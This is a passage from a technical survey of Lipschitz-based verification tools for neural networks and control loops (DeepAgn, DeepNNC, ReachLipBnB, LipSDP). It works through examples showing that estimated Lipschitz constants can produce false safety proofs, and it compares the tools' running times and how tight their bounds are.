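The rule uses only the network's outputs, so DeepAgn can analyze any network it can query. It needs the confidence value of each label, but not the weights or layer types.

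This opens the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one frame at a time and carry an internal state from each frame to the next. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a network has a Lipschitz constant because it can be unrolled into one copy per frame for a sequence of fixed length. The result is an ordinary feed-forward network with some extra units that only copy values forward. The LSTM, a common recurrent design, also multiplies signals together. A product has a Lipschitz constant only while its factors are bounded, which they are here if the inputs are bounded and the number of frames is finite. The argument shows that a constant exists, but DeepAgn never computes it.

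DeepNNC, introduced in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023), extends the idea to a whole control loop. At regular intervals, a network reads the state of a physical system (the plant), such as an aircraft's speeds and angles, and sends a control signal that stays fixed until the next reading. Between readings, the state follows a differential equation. The function w is one state variable at a chosen time t, as a function of the initial state, and evaluating w once takes one simulation from time 0 to t.

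DeepNNC runs a separate search for each time point, always starting from the initial states. Many other tools pass a set of possible states from one control step to the next and add some slack each time, so their sets can grow as the slack accumulates. DeepNNC avoids this build-up, but its results cover only the time points it searches, and the sawtooth formulas do not include the simulation's numerical error.

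A certified constant for the loop exists in principle. The DeepNNC paper derives one for a single control step of length δ: two states can move apart by at most the factor

(1 + L_u · L_n · δ) · exp(L_x · δ).

Here L_n is the Lipschitz constant of the network, and L_x and L_u bound how strongly the plant's rate of change depends on the state and on the control signal. The factors from successive steps multiply. With L_x = L_u = 1, L_n = 10 and δ = 0.1, each step contributes a factor of about 2.2, and after 20 steps the product is nearly 8 million. A search with such a large constant would hardly ever finish, which is why an estimate is appealing.

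### When the search stops too early

The rule fails on the simple function |2x − 1|, which equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1. After the search evaluates these two points, the steepest slope it has observed is 0, so K is 0. The tooth between the points is then flat, with height z = (1 + 1)/2 − 0 = 1. This equals the best value found, so the gap is 0 and the search stops. It reports a minimum of 1, but the true minimum is 0. A larger safety factor does not help, since any multiple of 0 is 0.

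Nested search has the same problem. On the pyramid, where w is the larger of |2x₁ − 1| and |2x₂ − 1|, the program evaluates w at the four corners of the square and gets 1 at each. Both inner searches stop with the value 1, so the outer search also estimates a slope of 0. The program reports a minimum of 1 after four evaluations, but the true minimum is 0, at the centre.

The two values do not have to be exactly equal. Let Δ be the difference between the values at the two ends of the interval. The rule makes K times the length of the interval equal to rΔ, and the formula for z then puts the tooth at

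z = lower end value − (r − 1)Δ/2.

The first gap is therefore (r − 1)Δ/2, regardless of the network's values between the ends. Moving the tip of the V from 0.5 to 0.475 makes the end values 0.95 and 1.05. With r = 1.1, the gap is 0.005, so a search with a tolerance of 0.01 stops immediately and returns a lower bound of 0.945.

This problem is worse for probabilities, because they can differ by at most 1. With r = 1.1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the first gap of any one-dimensional search over a probability is at most 0.05, so the search always stops after evaluating the two ends. Ruan and colleagues also estimated K in DeepGO's digit experiments, with a tolerance of 0.05. If the runs used r = 1.1, strict nesting and this tolerance at every level, they evaluated only the 256 images in which each of the eight pixels is fully black or fully white. A larger r would have required more evaluations.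 Neither the DeepAgn paper nor the DeepNNC paper gives the r used in its experiments in the main text.

### Would a minimum value for K help?

Older methods of this kind set a minimum value for the estimate. *Acceleration of univariate global optimization algorithms working with Lipschitz functions* (Lera and Sergeyev, 2013) replaces the steepest slope with a small positive number ξ whenever the slope is smaller than ξ. The paper uses ξ = 10⁻⁸, so the minimum matters only when the first evaluations return equal values. The formulas in the DeepAgn and DeepNNC papers have no such minimum, though their code could include one.

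A floor of this size would not help either tool. On the V it gives K = 1.1 · 10⁻⁸ and a gap of about 5 · 10⁻⁹, which is still below any practical tolerance. Lera and Sergeyev's method would continue, because it stops only when the interval chosen for the next evaluation is short enough, regardless of the gap. On the V it would then evaluate the middle, find the value 0 and raise K to 2.2. A program that stops on the gap would need a floor above 0.02 to reach the middle at a tolerance of 0.01. Even then, its bounds would be certain to hold only if the floor were a valid Lipschitz constant.

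The combination of a floor and the interval rule can still fail. Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1 and four hidden units:

w(x) = ReLU(x) − 18·ReLU(x − 0.7) + 36·ReLU(x − 0.8) − 18·ReLU(x − 0.9).

This is the straight line w = x with a narrow dip between 0.7 and 0.9, where the output falls to −1 at x = 0.8. The best constant is 19. The values at the two ends are 0 and 1, so the first estimated slope is 1 and the floor has no effect. The program then moves towards x = 0, where the line is lowest, and each new point on the line gives a slope of 1 again.

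| Function | Safety factor | Search stops on | Evaluations | Reported lower bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V with tip at 0.5 | any | gap | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| V with tip at 0.475 | 1.1 | gap | 2 | 0.945 | 0 |
| Pyramid | any | gap | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Line with a dip | 1.1 | gap | 3 | −0.002 | −1 |
| Line with a dip | 2 | gap | 7 | −0.008 | −1 |
| Line with a dip | 1.1 | interval length | 5 | −0.0001 | −1 |

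The tolerance is 0.01 throughout. In the last row, an interval counts as short enough when its length is below this value. If the safety requirement were that w stay above −0.5, the network would violate it, but all three searches on the line with a dip would report it as proved.

### The argument from the limit

Zhang and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that, as the number of evaluations grows, the steepest observed slope approaches the steepest slope of the function, so r times the observed slope eventually exceeds the best constant. Even if this were true, it would not support a result from a search that stops after finitely many evaluations, because the program cannot determine whether its estimate exceeds the best constant yet.

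The claim about the limit is also false in general. It requires the evaluated points to come close together around the steepest part of the function, but a sawtooth search stops placing points in an interval once its tooth lies above the best value found. In the example with the dip and r = 1.1, the interval from 0.089 to 1 soon has a tooth of height 0.043, and the best value found is 0. All later points lie on the straight part near x = 0, so K stays at 1.1 however long the program runs.

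The convergence proofs for the two tools have a related gap. They rely on the lower bound rising with every evaluation, which it does, apart from ties, when K is fixed. When a new point raises K, all the teeth become deeper and the bound can fall. With a floor and the interval rule, the bound for the V drops from almost 1 to −0.05 at the third evaluation. For the same reason, the bounds of an interrupted run lack the steady improvement that Zhang and colleagues describe for DeepAgn.

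Lera and Sergeyev state that, under this rule, an endless run finds the global minimum if, from some point on, the estimate for the interval containing the minimiser is at least as large as the function's Lipschitz constant on that interval. They also prove that every function has a safety factor large enough to ensure this. For the line with a dip, any factor of at least 19 is enough, because it makes K valid from the start. But a user would have to know the function's slopes to choose that factor, and could then set K without estimating it.

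### Local tuning

DeepNNC has a second version of the rule, which gives each interval its own constant. Zhang and colleagues took it from an algorithm that Sergeyev published in 1995. Let mᵢ be the observed slope on interval i and dᵢ its length, and let M and D be the largest slope and the largest length among all the intervals. The constant for interval i is

Kᵢ = r · max(mᵢ₋₁, mᵢ, mᵢ₊₁, M · dᵢ/D).

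The first three terms are the slopes on the interval and its two neighbours. The last term is the steepest slope found anywhere, scaled down for short intervals. In a long interval, where little is known about the function, the estimate is close to the global one. In a short interval, it depends on the nearby slopes. Flat parts of the function therefore get shallow teeth and need few further evaluations.

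Local tuning can greatly reduce the number of evaluations. Lera and Sergeyev tested several methods on 20 functions of one input, to an accuracy of one ten-thousandth of the interval. On average, Piyavskii's method with the exact constant needed 315 evaluations, the global estimate 242 and local tuning 65. When the required accuracy was a hundred times finer, the averages were 2,919, 2,372 and 96. Lera and Sergeyev's procedure was to start with r = 1.1 and raise it in steps of 0.1 until every search had found the known minimum. All the methods found all the minima at 1.1, but a verifier can't choose r this way because it has no known minimum to compare with.

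Local tuning can also introduce a failure by discounting a steep slope that the program has already measured. Suppose the steepest slope so far is 10, the longest interval has length 0.5, and the current interval has length 0.1, equal values at its ends, and slopes of at most 1 next to it. With r = 1.1, the local constant is 1.1 · max(1, 10 · 0.2) = 2.2, and the tooth reaches 0.11 below the end values. With the global estimate of 11, it would reach 0.55 below them. A dip with slopes of 5 could reach 0.25 below the end values, which is deeper than the local tooth but within the global one.

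*Parallel Information Algorithm with Local Tuning for Solving Multidimensional GO Problems* (Sergeyev, 2011) measured how often such failures occur on 100 functions of two inputs. Searches with a global estimate found the minimum in all 100 cases, using about 1,600 evaluations each. Searches with local tuning used about 350 but missed the minimum in two to four cases, even with a safety factor of 2.9. A few misses per hundred may be acceptable in engineering design, where a nearly optimal answer is still useful, but in verification each miss could be a false proof of safety.

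### DeepAgn on images, text and sound

DeepAgn's main output is a safe radius, which is how far the chosen inputs can move before the network's label changes. The program finds it by binary search over the size of the region, computing ranges at each size. Zhang and colleagues describe the radius as the size at which the range of the original label's confidence meets the range of another label's.

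Comparing two ranges in this way can make the radius too small. With ten labels, the original label's confidence could fall from 0.5 to 0.3 while a second label's falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the other eight share the rest. The two ranges overlap, but the original label leads by 0.1 everywhere. A radius that is too small is still safe, but an estimated constant that is too small can make the ranges too narrow and the radius too large.

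Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this danger by fixing K at different values. With K = 0.1, DeepAgn returned a false safe radius. With K at 1 or more, which they say is larger than the best constant, it found the correct radius, and raising K further only increased the number of iterations. Someone without a reference answer could run a similar test by repeating a search with a larger constant. A different answer would show that the first constant was too small, but the same answer would not prove it valid. For example, the searches with r = 1.1 and r = 2 on the line with a dip both return an incorrect minimum of about 0.

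In the same series of tests, the running time grew exponentially with the number of pixels that could change. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it can be used on any type of network, but its running time still limits how many inputs it can handle.

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepAgn with POPQORN on recurrent networks that classify MNIST digits. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) encloses each activation between two straight lines and each product of LSTM signals between two planes, and carries these linear bounds back from the output to the input. A binary search then finds a radius within which the label provably cannot change. The comparison uses average radii.

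| Network | Frames | DeepAgn radius | DeepAgn time | POPQORN radius | POPQORN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 4 | 0.134 | 254 s | 0.033 | 1.3 s |
| Plain recurrent | 14 | 0.325 | 228 s | 0.234 | 11.7 s |
| Plain recurrent | 56 | 0.437 | 314 s | no result | no result |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.320 | 251 s | 0.0004 | 308 s |
| LSTM | 56 | 0.634 | 492 s | 0.031 | 557 s |

All five networks have 64 hidden units. DeepAgn's radii are larger in every row, and in another set of networks they are 21 to 40 times as large. Its running time changes little with sequence length for the plain networks and only doubles for the LSTMs. However, POPQORN was roughly 20 to 190 times as fast on the plain networks it could handle.

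The radii may not measure the same thing. Ko and colleagues' standard calculation lets all the pixels change together, with each frame of the sequence changing by up to the radius. Zhang and colleagues do not state in the main text which pixels each tool could change. DeepAgn can hardly have changed them all, because a nested search over the 784 pixels of a standard MNIST image would need 2⁷⁸⁴ evaluations even with only two per pixel. In the other DeepAgn case studies, six or seven inputs change. If DeepAgn varied a few pixels and POPQORN varied all of them, DeepAgn's radius would be larger even if both tools were perfectly accurate, because a change to a few pixels is a special case of a change to all of them. POPQORN can restrict the change to part of the input, which would have allowed a fair test.

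POPQORN's radius is a proved lower limit on the true safe radius, while DeepAgn's is an estimate of the true radius and depends on K, so POPQORN's should be smaller. Ko and colleagues make this distinction when they compare POPQORN with CLEVER, which computes a safe radius from an estimated local Lipschitz constant. CLEVER's values were close to the smallest changes that actual attacks needed, but Ko and colleagues call them uncertified. By the same standard, DeepAgn's radii are also uncertified when the constant is estimated.

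DeepAgn's two case studies show more clearly what kinds of network it can handle. One network sorts one-second sound clips of 8,000 values into 35 classes, and DeepAgn varied seven of those values. Zhang and colleagues report an exact maximum safe radius of 0.1591, but also describe the network as safe at 0.2 and unsafe at 0.3. If all three results refer to the same clip and the same measure of change, the first two contradict each other. The other network reads words from scanned documents with convolutional and LSTM layers, a combination that Zhang and colleagues believed no other verifier could handle at the time. By varying six pixels, DeepAgn produced an image in which the network reads one letter as "B" (49.12% confidence) instead of "R" (49.10%). The misreading is easy to confirm, but the claim that no smaller change would cause it depends on the lower bound, which in turn depends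 on the estimated constant.

### DeepNNC on six control problems

Zhang and colleagues present a theorem that DeepNNC is sound at any time: even if the user interrupts it before the gap has closed, the interval that it reports contains the true range. The proof takes the interval from a to b in which the minimum lies, at a point x*, and uses

w(a) − w(x*) ≤ Kᵢ(x* − a) and w(b) − w(x*) ≤ Kᵢ(b − x*).

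Averaging the two inequalities shows that the tooth is at or below the minimum. Both hold if Kᵢ is a valid constant for the interval, but the estimation rules do not ensure this. On the V, after two evaluations, the first inequality would become 1 ≤ 0. The estimate is also least reliable when the search is interrupted early, since it then depends on only a few slopes.

The experiments cover six benchmark control problems, each with four controllers that differ in their activation functions. DeepNNC took 0.42 to 3.69 seconds to compute the reachable set at a given time. Zhang and colleagues report average speed-ups of 768 times over ReachNN*, 37 times over Sherlock and 56 times over Verisig 2.0. ReachNN* and Verisig 2.0 approximate the controller by polynomials with an error band. The version of Sherlock used here is a later one that extends the range analysis tool to control loops.

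The largest figure depends heavily on one run, in which ReachNN* needed 13,350 seconds for the sixth problem with a sigmoid controller. That is more than two thirds of its total time over the 21 runs it completed. The median speed-up over those runs is about 120. DeepNNC is still faster on every problem, but the comparison is between the time it takes to compute an estimate and the time the other tools take to compute enclosures built to contain every reachable state.

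To check accuracy, Zhang and colleagues ran simulations from 1,000 initial states on a regular grid and drew the smallest convex shape around the states the simulations reached. All of those states lay inside DeepNNC's sets. The areas were as follows.

| Problem and activation | Grid | DeepNNC | DeepNNC ÷ grid | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sigmoid | 0.303 | 7.77 | 25.6 | 21 |
| 2, sigmoid | 5.73 | 12 | 2.1 | 52 |
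| 5, sigmoid | 1.71 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 3.65 |
| 5, tanh | 1.27 | 3.43 | 2.7 | 3.80 |
| 6, sigmoid | 3.54 | 6.24 | 1.8 | 6.54 |
| 6, tanh | 3.64 | 6.67 | 1.8 | 7.21 |

DeepNNC's areas are about twice as large as those from the grid in most cases and 26 times as large in one, though Zhang and colleagues call them slightly larger. Part of the excess may come from using separate ranges for two state variables, which together form a rectangle. A rectangle around a thin, slanting set has much more area than the set itself and can overlap a dangerous region that no trajectory enters. This weakens the accompanying completeness theorem, under which any overlap counts as proof of danger once the tolerance is close to zero. DeepNNC's sets are much smaller than Verisig 2.0's on the first two problems and 4% to 10% smaller on the others.

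The grid test is useful evidence against large errors, since a badly wrong constant would probably have left some of the 1,000 states outside. It cannot rule out a narrow dip, because 1,000 points spread evenly over three uncertain initial values allow only ten settings of each.

DeepNNC also limits the number of iterations per input to k_max. Raising k_max from 3 to 10,000 made the sets tighter, as did lowering the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.0005. When the limit stops an inner search before its gap closes, the program has to draw the outer search's teeth from the inner search's lower bound rather than from the best value found.

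The largest example is an aircraft with 12 state variables, six of which are uncertain at the start. The benchmark lets each of the six vary between 0 and 1, and requires the sideways position and three angles to stay within given limits for two seconds. Zhang and colleagues searched only the part where all six lie between 0.9 and 1, which is one millionth of the full region by volume. They found states outside the limits and concluded that the system is unsafe. A single simulated flight that leaves the limits is enough to support this conclusion, so it does not need a valid Lipschitz constant, but a proof of safety would have to cover the whole region.

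### Separating the search from the bound

A program can use an estimated constant to decide where to evaluate the network next, then compute the final lower bound from the same points with a certified constant. The bound is then valid even if the estimate is far too small. The search needs more evaluations, however, because the certified constant determines how fast the gap between the lower bound and the smallest value found closes. This works when the network's weights are available, since a certified constant can be computed from them, as ReachLipBnB does. For a black box, searching with an estimated constant is still a good way to look for counterexamples.

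Zhang's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Robustness Verification on Learning-enabled Systems with Provable Guarantees*, covers DeepAgn and DeepNNC and adds a third tool, Vood, which analyzes detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data. For random noise, Vood estimates the constant with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest values in a sample to the largest possible value. This replaces the fixed safety factor with a margin that depends on the data. But the extrapolated constant can still be too small if every sample misses a narrow dip, because the samples then contain no information about the dip's slopes.

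For other changes to the input, Vood uses a space-filling curve, which winds through the whole box so that a single position along it represents several inputs. The DeepNNC paper suggests the same method for problems with many inputs. The curve replaces nested searches with a single one, but the search still gets harder as inputs are added. With N inputs, Sergeyev's bound on the change in w between two positions on the curve is proportional to the Nth root of the distance between them. Halving this bound therefore requires points 2ᴺ times as close together.

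## ReachLipBnB: splitting boxes with a certified constant

*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) computes a certified Lipschitz constant from the network's weights before the search begins. It then splits the input region into boxes, rather than nesting searches, and bounds each box from a single evaluation at its centre. The method is meant for networks with few inputs and large input regions, mainly controllers.

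### The centre bound

Let a box have centre c and sides of length s₁, …, sₙ. The Lipschitz condition gives w(x) ≥ w(c) − K‖x − c‖ for every x in the box. The corners are the points farthest from the centre, at a distance of half the diagonal:

r = ½ · √(s₁² + … + sₙ²).

Therefore w(x) ≥ w(c) − K · r everywhere in the box. This lower bound is called the centre bound. The value w(c) is also an upper bound on the minimum, so one run of the network gives both bounds, which differ by K · r. A constant valid on the whole region is also valid on every part of it, so the program computes K only once.

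With one input, the centre bound is weaker than the sawtooth because each box uses only its own evaluation. For the V-shaped function |2x − 1| with K = 4 and a tolerance of 0.01, the centre bound needs 27 evaluations and the sawtooth needs 13. The centre bound's advantage is that the same formula works for any number of inputs. On the two-input pyramid, where w is the larger of |2x₁ − 1| and |2x₂ − 1| and K = 2, the search goes as follows.

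| Boxes that reach the middle of the square | Total evaluations | Value at centre | K · r | Centre bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.414 | −1.414 |
| 0.5 × 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.118 | −0.618 |
| 0.5 × 0.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.707 | −0.207 |
| 0.25 × 0.5 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.559 | −0.059 |
| 0.25 × 0.25 | 23 | 0.25 | 0.354 | −0.104 |

The program needs seven evaluations to prove that w stays above −0.3, while nested search needed ten. At a tolerance of 0.01, it finishes after 63 evaluations, compared with 261 for strict nesting, because it discards the boxes away from the middle as soon as it has evaluated them.

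### The search loop

ReachLipBnB runs the usual branch-and-bound loop with the centre bound as its lower bound. In each round it takes the boxes with the lowest bounds (up to 512 in the experiments), cuts each in half across its longest side, bounds the halves and prunes. It stops when the gap is below ε or, if only the sign of the minimum matters, as soon as the lowest bound reaches 0 or the best value found is negative.

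The program starts each round by splitting the box with the lowest bound, because the overall lower bound cannot rise until that box is split. Cutting the box's longest side shortens its diagonal the most.

In the last row of the table, the smaller boxes have a lower bound than the boxes they came from, which is a flaw in the plain centre bound. The program corrects this by giving each box its parent's bound if that is higher. Entesari and colleagues also test a refinement in which the program looks ahead by cutting a box into four, computing the centre bound of each part, and using the lowest of the four if it is higher than the box's own bound.

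The search always ends. If the half diagonal of a box is at most ε/K, its two bounds differ by at most ε. Once such a box has the lowest bound, the best value found is within ε of that bound and the search stops. Until then, each round splits a larger box, and repeated halving can produce only finitely many boxes that large. Entesari and colleagues reach the same conclusion by checking the two conditions of a standard convergence proof for branch and bound. The tolerance applies to the whole search, so errors do not add up from one input to the next as they can in DeepGO.

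### LipSDP: a constant from a matrix inequality

The program gets its constant from LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. LipSDP's only assumption about the activation function is that a line through any two points of its graph has a slope between two known numbers, α and β. For ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent these are 0 and 1.

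Compare the network's behaviour at two inputs that differ by d. For hidden unit i, let uᵢ be the change in the number that enters the activation and vᵢ the change in the number that leaves it. The slope limits place vᵢ between αuᵢ and βuᵢ, which is the same as

(vᵢ − αuᵢ)(βuᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0.

With slopes between 0 and 1, this becomes vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0. LipSDP then looks for a number ρ and a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each hidden unit such that

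ρ‖d‖² − (change in w)² − Σ λᵢ vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0

for all values of d and v, including combinations that the network can never produce. In a network with one hidden layer, u = W₁d and the change in w is W₂v, so the left side is a quadratic function of d and v. It is never negative exactly when the symmetric matrix of its coefficients has no negative eigenvalue. That condition is LipSDP's matrix inequality, which Fazlyab and colleagues write with all the signs reversed.

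A solution proves the Lipschitz bound because, for any two real inputs, the slope limits make every term vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) zero or positive. The sum is then zero or positive too, so the inequality implies that ρ‖d‖² is at least the square of the change in w, which makes √ρ a valid constant. The matrix depends linearly on ρ and the weights, so a semidefinite programming solver can find the smallest ρ.

The small network f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x) allows a check by hand. Here u₁ = 2d, u₂ = −2d, and the output changes by v₁ + v₂. With ρ = 4 and both weights equal to 2,

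4d² − (v₁ + v₂)² − 2v₁(2d − v₁) − 2v₂(−2d − v₂) = (2d − v₁ + v₂)².

The right side is a square, so it is never negative, which proves the constant √4 = 2.

For deeper networks, the matrix has one row for each input and each hidden unit. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) shows that, with one hidden layer, the inequality always has a solution, since a large enough ρ satisfies it. The solver's time grows quickly with the number of hidden units. Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for 500 units and 12 minutes for 3,000. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gets the same constant faster by replacing the large matrix constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. Solvers round their results, so a strict proof has to check the returned matrix or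 add a small margin to ρ.

The most accurate variant of LipSDP, by Fazlyab and colleagues, is unsound. It also links pairs of hidden units, assuming that the slope limits hold for the difference between two units' changes. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) disproves this assumption. Suppose the input of one ReLU unit rises from −1.5 to 0 and the input of another rises from 0 to 1. The input changes differ by 0.5, while the output changes, 0 and 1, differ by −1, which gives a slope of −2. The paper also gives a network with two hidden units that closely follows the cosine function, whose steepest slope is 1. The linked variant accepts any constant for this network, however small. ReachLipBnB uses separate weights without links, so the error does not affect it.

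### Localising the constant

The slope limits 0 and 1 cover every possible input to a unit, but a unit often uses only part of its range. In *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) first bound the input to each activation when the network's input stays in a given box, then give each unit its own slope limits. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input stays positive and 0 if it stays negative, so only ReLUs whose input may change sign keep the full range of slopes. For a hyperbolic tangent, the limits are the smallest and largest slopes on the interval that bounds its input.

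In their example, a digit classifier with 200 hidden units has a global constant of 14.38 and a local one of 6.75. With the local constant, they prove that the label of one image cannot change while every pixel stays within 0.059 of its original value. With the global constant, they can prove this only up to 0.028.

ReachLipBnB uses this local version only once per minimisation, on the whole starting region, so the constant stays the same as the boxes shrink, even where the network is much flatter. For the line with a narrow dip between 0.7 and 0.9, the best constant is 19 on the whole interval but 1 on the part from 0 to 0.7, where three of the network's four hidden units are off. Computing a new constant for each box would tighten the bounds, but it would require solving a semidefinite program every time.

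### A network that controls a linear system

Entesari and colleagues extend the method to systems whose next state is Ax + Bf(x), where x is the current state, f is the network controller, and A and B are fixed matrices. To find how far the next state can reach in a direction c, the program minimises cᵀ(Ax + Bf(x)). This minimisation also requires a Lipschitz constant.

Adding a constant for the plant to a constant for the controller would be valid but wasteful, because a controller often counteracts the plant's motion. Suppose the next state is x − ReLU(x), where x is a single number. Each part has the constant 1, so the sum gives 2. But the next state equals x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so the best constant is 1. Entesari and colleagues put the plant and the network into the same matrix inequality, which accounts for this cancellation. In the example, ρ = 1 and a weight of 2 give

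d² − (d − v)² − 2v(d − v) = v²,

which is never negative, so the combined constant is 1.

The program encloses the reachable states in one box per time step. A box with sides parallel to the axes fits a long, slanting set badly, so the program rotates it. To choose the rotation, it simulates sample trajectories and applies principal component analysis to the states they reach at each step, which gives perpendicular directions ordered by how widely the states spread along them. The program then finds the lowest and highest value in each direction, which takes two minimisations per state variable. In the rotated coordinates the region is an ordinary box, so the search works as before. A poor sample can make the box larger than necessary but cannot make it invalid, because the program proves the bounds for every state in the previous box.

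The samples also provide the initial best value, but the printed algorithm computes it incorrectly. It evaluates the objective at the sampled next states, which may lie outside the current box. A value from outside the box could be lower than the true minimum and cause the algorithm to discard boxes it needs. The correct initial value is the lowest cᵀx among the sampled next states.

Unlike DeepNNC, ReachLipBnB passes its box from one step to the next, so any excess can build up, and the tolerance adds more at every step.

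### Results on the double integrator

The main timing test is the double integrator, which models the position and velocity of a body under a force. The benchmark comes from *Reach-SDP* (2020), which uses semidefinite programming to enclose the reachable states. Initial positions range from 2.5 to 3 and initial velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. Entesari and colleagues trained a controller with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units and analysed five time steps, which required 20 minimisations.

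ReachLipBnB took 0.989 seconds at a tolerance of 0.1, 1.204 seconds at 0.01 and 1.518 seconds at 0.001. Reach-SDP took 2.01 seconds, and Reach-LP took 0.89 seconds. Reach-LP, introduced in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), uses linear relaxations on parts of the initial set.

These times are not enough to rank the methods, because a ranking would also need the sizes of the computed sets, which Entesari and colleagues compare only in a plot. Running times also vary greatly between studies. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), the longer paper on Reach-LP, reports 42.57 seconds for Reach-SDP on the double integrator, 21 times as long as Entesari and colleagues report. For Reach-LP with the initial set split into 16 parts, it reports 0.263 seconds and a smaller error than for Reach-SDP.

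Entesari and colleagues also ran their program with the look-ahead refinement, and with a second controller trained to have a lower Lipschitz constant.

| Tolerance | Original: time | Original: branches | Refined bounds: time | Refined bounds: branches | Lower constant: time | Lower constant: branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.989 s | 1,100 | 1.061 s | 500 | 0.949 s | 200 |
| 0.01 | 1.204 s | 4,300 | 1.574 s | 2,300 | 1.064 s | 1,500 |
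| 0.001 | 1.518 s | 8,800 | 2.384 s | 5,200 | 1.226 s | 2,900 |

In the original version, a tolerance 100 times finer needs eight times as many branches but only about 50% more time. Each additional branch adds roughly 70 microseconds, which leaves about 0.9 seconds that do not depend on branching. Most of this is probably the time LipSDP takes to compute the constants. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) reports a time of 0.8 seconds for LipSDP on a similar double integrator.

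The refinement cuts the number of branches by 40% to 55% but makes every run slower, because the program evaluates more points for each box. It is useful mainly when memory is limited.

Training for a lower constant reduces the number of branches to between a fifth and a third of the original, but saves only 4% to 19% of the time because the fixed part of the running time remains. The second controller is also a different function with different reachable sets. Entesari and colleagues report neither the two constants nor how well each controller steers the system, so the results do not show how much control performance, if any, is lost in exchange for the faster proof. Pauli and colleagues, who use LipSDP's matrix inequality to limit the constant during training, note that a stricter limit generally makes the network fit its training data less well.

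### The quadrotor and its three thin dimensions

The largest test is a quadrotor with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. Its controller has two hidden layers of 32 units, and the analysis covers 12 steps of 0.1 seconds. The initial position ranges are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05 wide, but each velocity range is only 0.0002 wide.

The first step is close to a three-dimensional problem. The three velocities add less than one part in 100,000 to the diagonal of the initial box, and the longest-side rule doesn't cut a velocity range until every position range is shorter than 0.0002. At later steps, the reachable states still depend almost entirely on the three starting positions. If the controller is nearly linear over such a small region, the states stay close to a flat three-dimensional set, and the rotated boxes can be thin in the other directions. The test is therefore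 weak evidence that the method can handle six inputs that all vary widely.

Even so, the search was slow. The original paper shows the resulting sets but gives no running time. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) reports 2,170 seconds for ReachLipBnB at a tolerance of 0.001, compared with 18.8 seconds for Reach-LP. That tolerance is five times the initial width of each velocity range, so the boxes may also have become much thicker than the true sets in those directions.

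### Later work by the same group

Entesari and Fazlyab's method, which appeared a month after ReachLipBnB, keeps the same branching rules but replaces the centre bound with DeepPoly, a linear relaxation. It also searches from the initial states at every time step, so no excess carries over from one step to the next. On the quadrotor, it took 214 seconds, a tenth of ReachLipBnB's time, although it solved 426 minimisation problems instead of 192. On the double integrator, it took 9.96 seconds against ReachLipBnB's 2.45 because it bounded the sets in many more directions, though the time per problem was similar.

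Sharifi and Fazlyab return to bounds from the centre of the box and add the network's gradient at that point. Let g be the gradient and M a proved limit on how fast the gradient can change (a bound on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). For a box whose n sides all have length 2h,

w(x) ≥ w(c) − h(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) − M n h²/2.

The centre bound allows for w falling at the rate K in every direction. The new bound uses the actual slope at the centre, and its last term shrinks with the square of the box's size, so it is tighter on small boxes where the network changes more slowly than K allows. The program computes both bounds and keeps the tighter one. The method needs smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, since the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at its kinks.

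On a quadrotor with tanh activations and a tolerance of 0.01, the gradient reduced the number of branches from 4.89 million to 0.93 million and the time from 679 to 386 seconds. It did so even though the new program used LipLT, which is faster than LipSDP but generally gives looser constants. When Sharifi and Fazlyab ran the new program with LipSDP, it needed 0.46 million branches and 181 seconds, of which LipSDP took only 7. With the norm product, it needed 1.67 million branches and 711 seconds. On the small double integrator, LipLT was fastest, because LipSDP alone took longer than the whole search with LipLT.

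In a test with two obstacles, the new method proved that the quadrotor avoids both, while ReachLipBnB exceeded the memory limit of 20,000 active boxes that Sharifi and Fazlyab had set. The search with the centre bound alone finished in the timing runs, so the failure was due to the limit as well as the looser bound.

More recent work could also supply better constants for the centre bound. *ExLipBaB* (2026) uses branch and bound to find the best constant of a piecewise linear network on a given region. It divides the region into polyhedra, on each of which the network is linear, and searches for the one with the steepest slope. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) points out that local constants are easier to compute on small regions, and that below a certain size a program can find them to any accuracy in polynomial time. A verifier that recomputed its constant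 as the boxes shrank could use this, but it would run faster overall only if avoiding branches saved more time than the recomputation added.

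## Searching over image rotations and shifts: GeoRobust and sound pixel bounds

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels gives a classifier 150,528 inputs, far too many for the searches described so far. But if we only need to check whether the classifier still recognises the photograph after a rotation of up to 20°, the possible images depend on one number, the angle. GeoRobust applies Lipschitz optimization to the network's output as the angle varies, using an estimated Lipschitz constant. Batten and colleagues apply it to the pixel values instead, using a certified constant to bound each pixel as the angle changes, and use a different kind of verifier for the network.

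### One to four parameters instead of thousands of pixels

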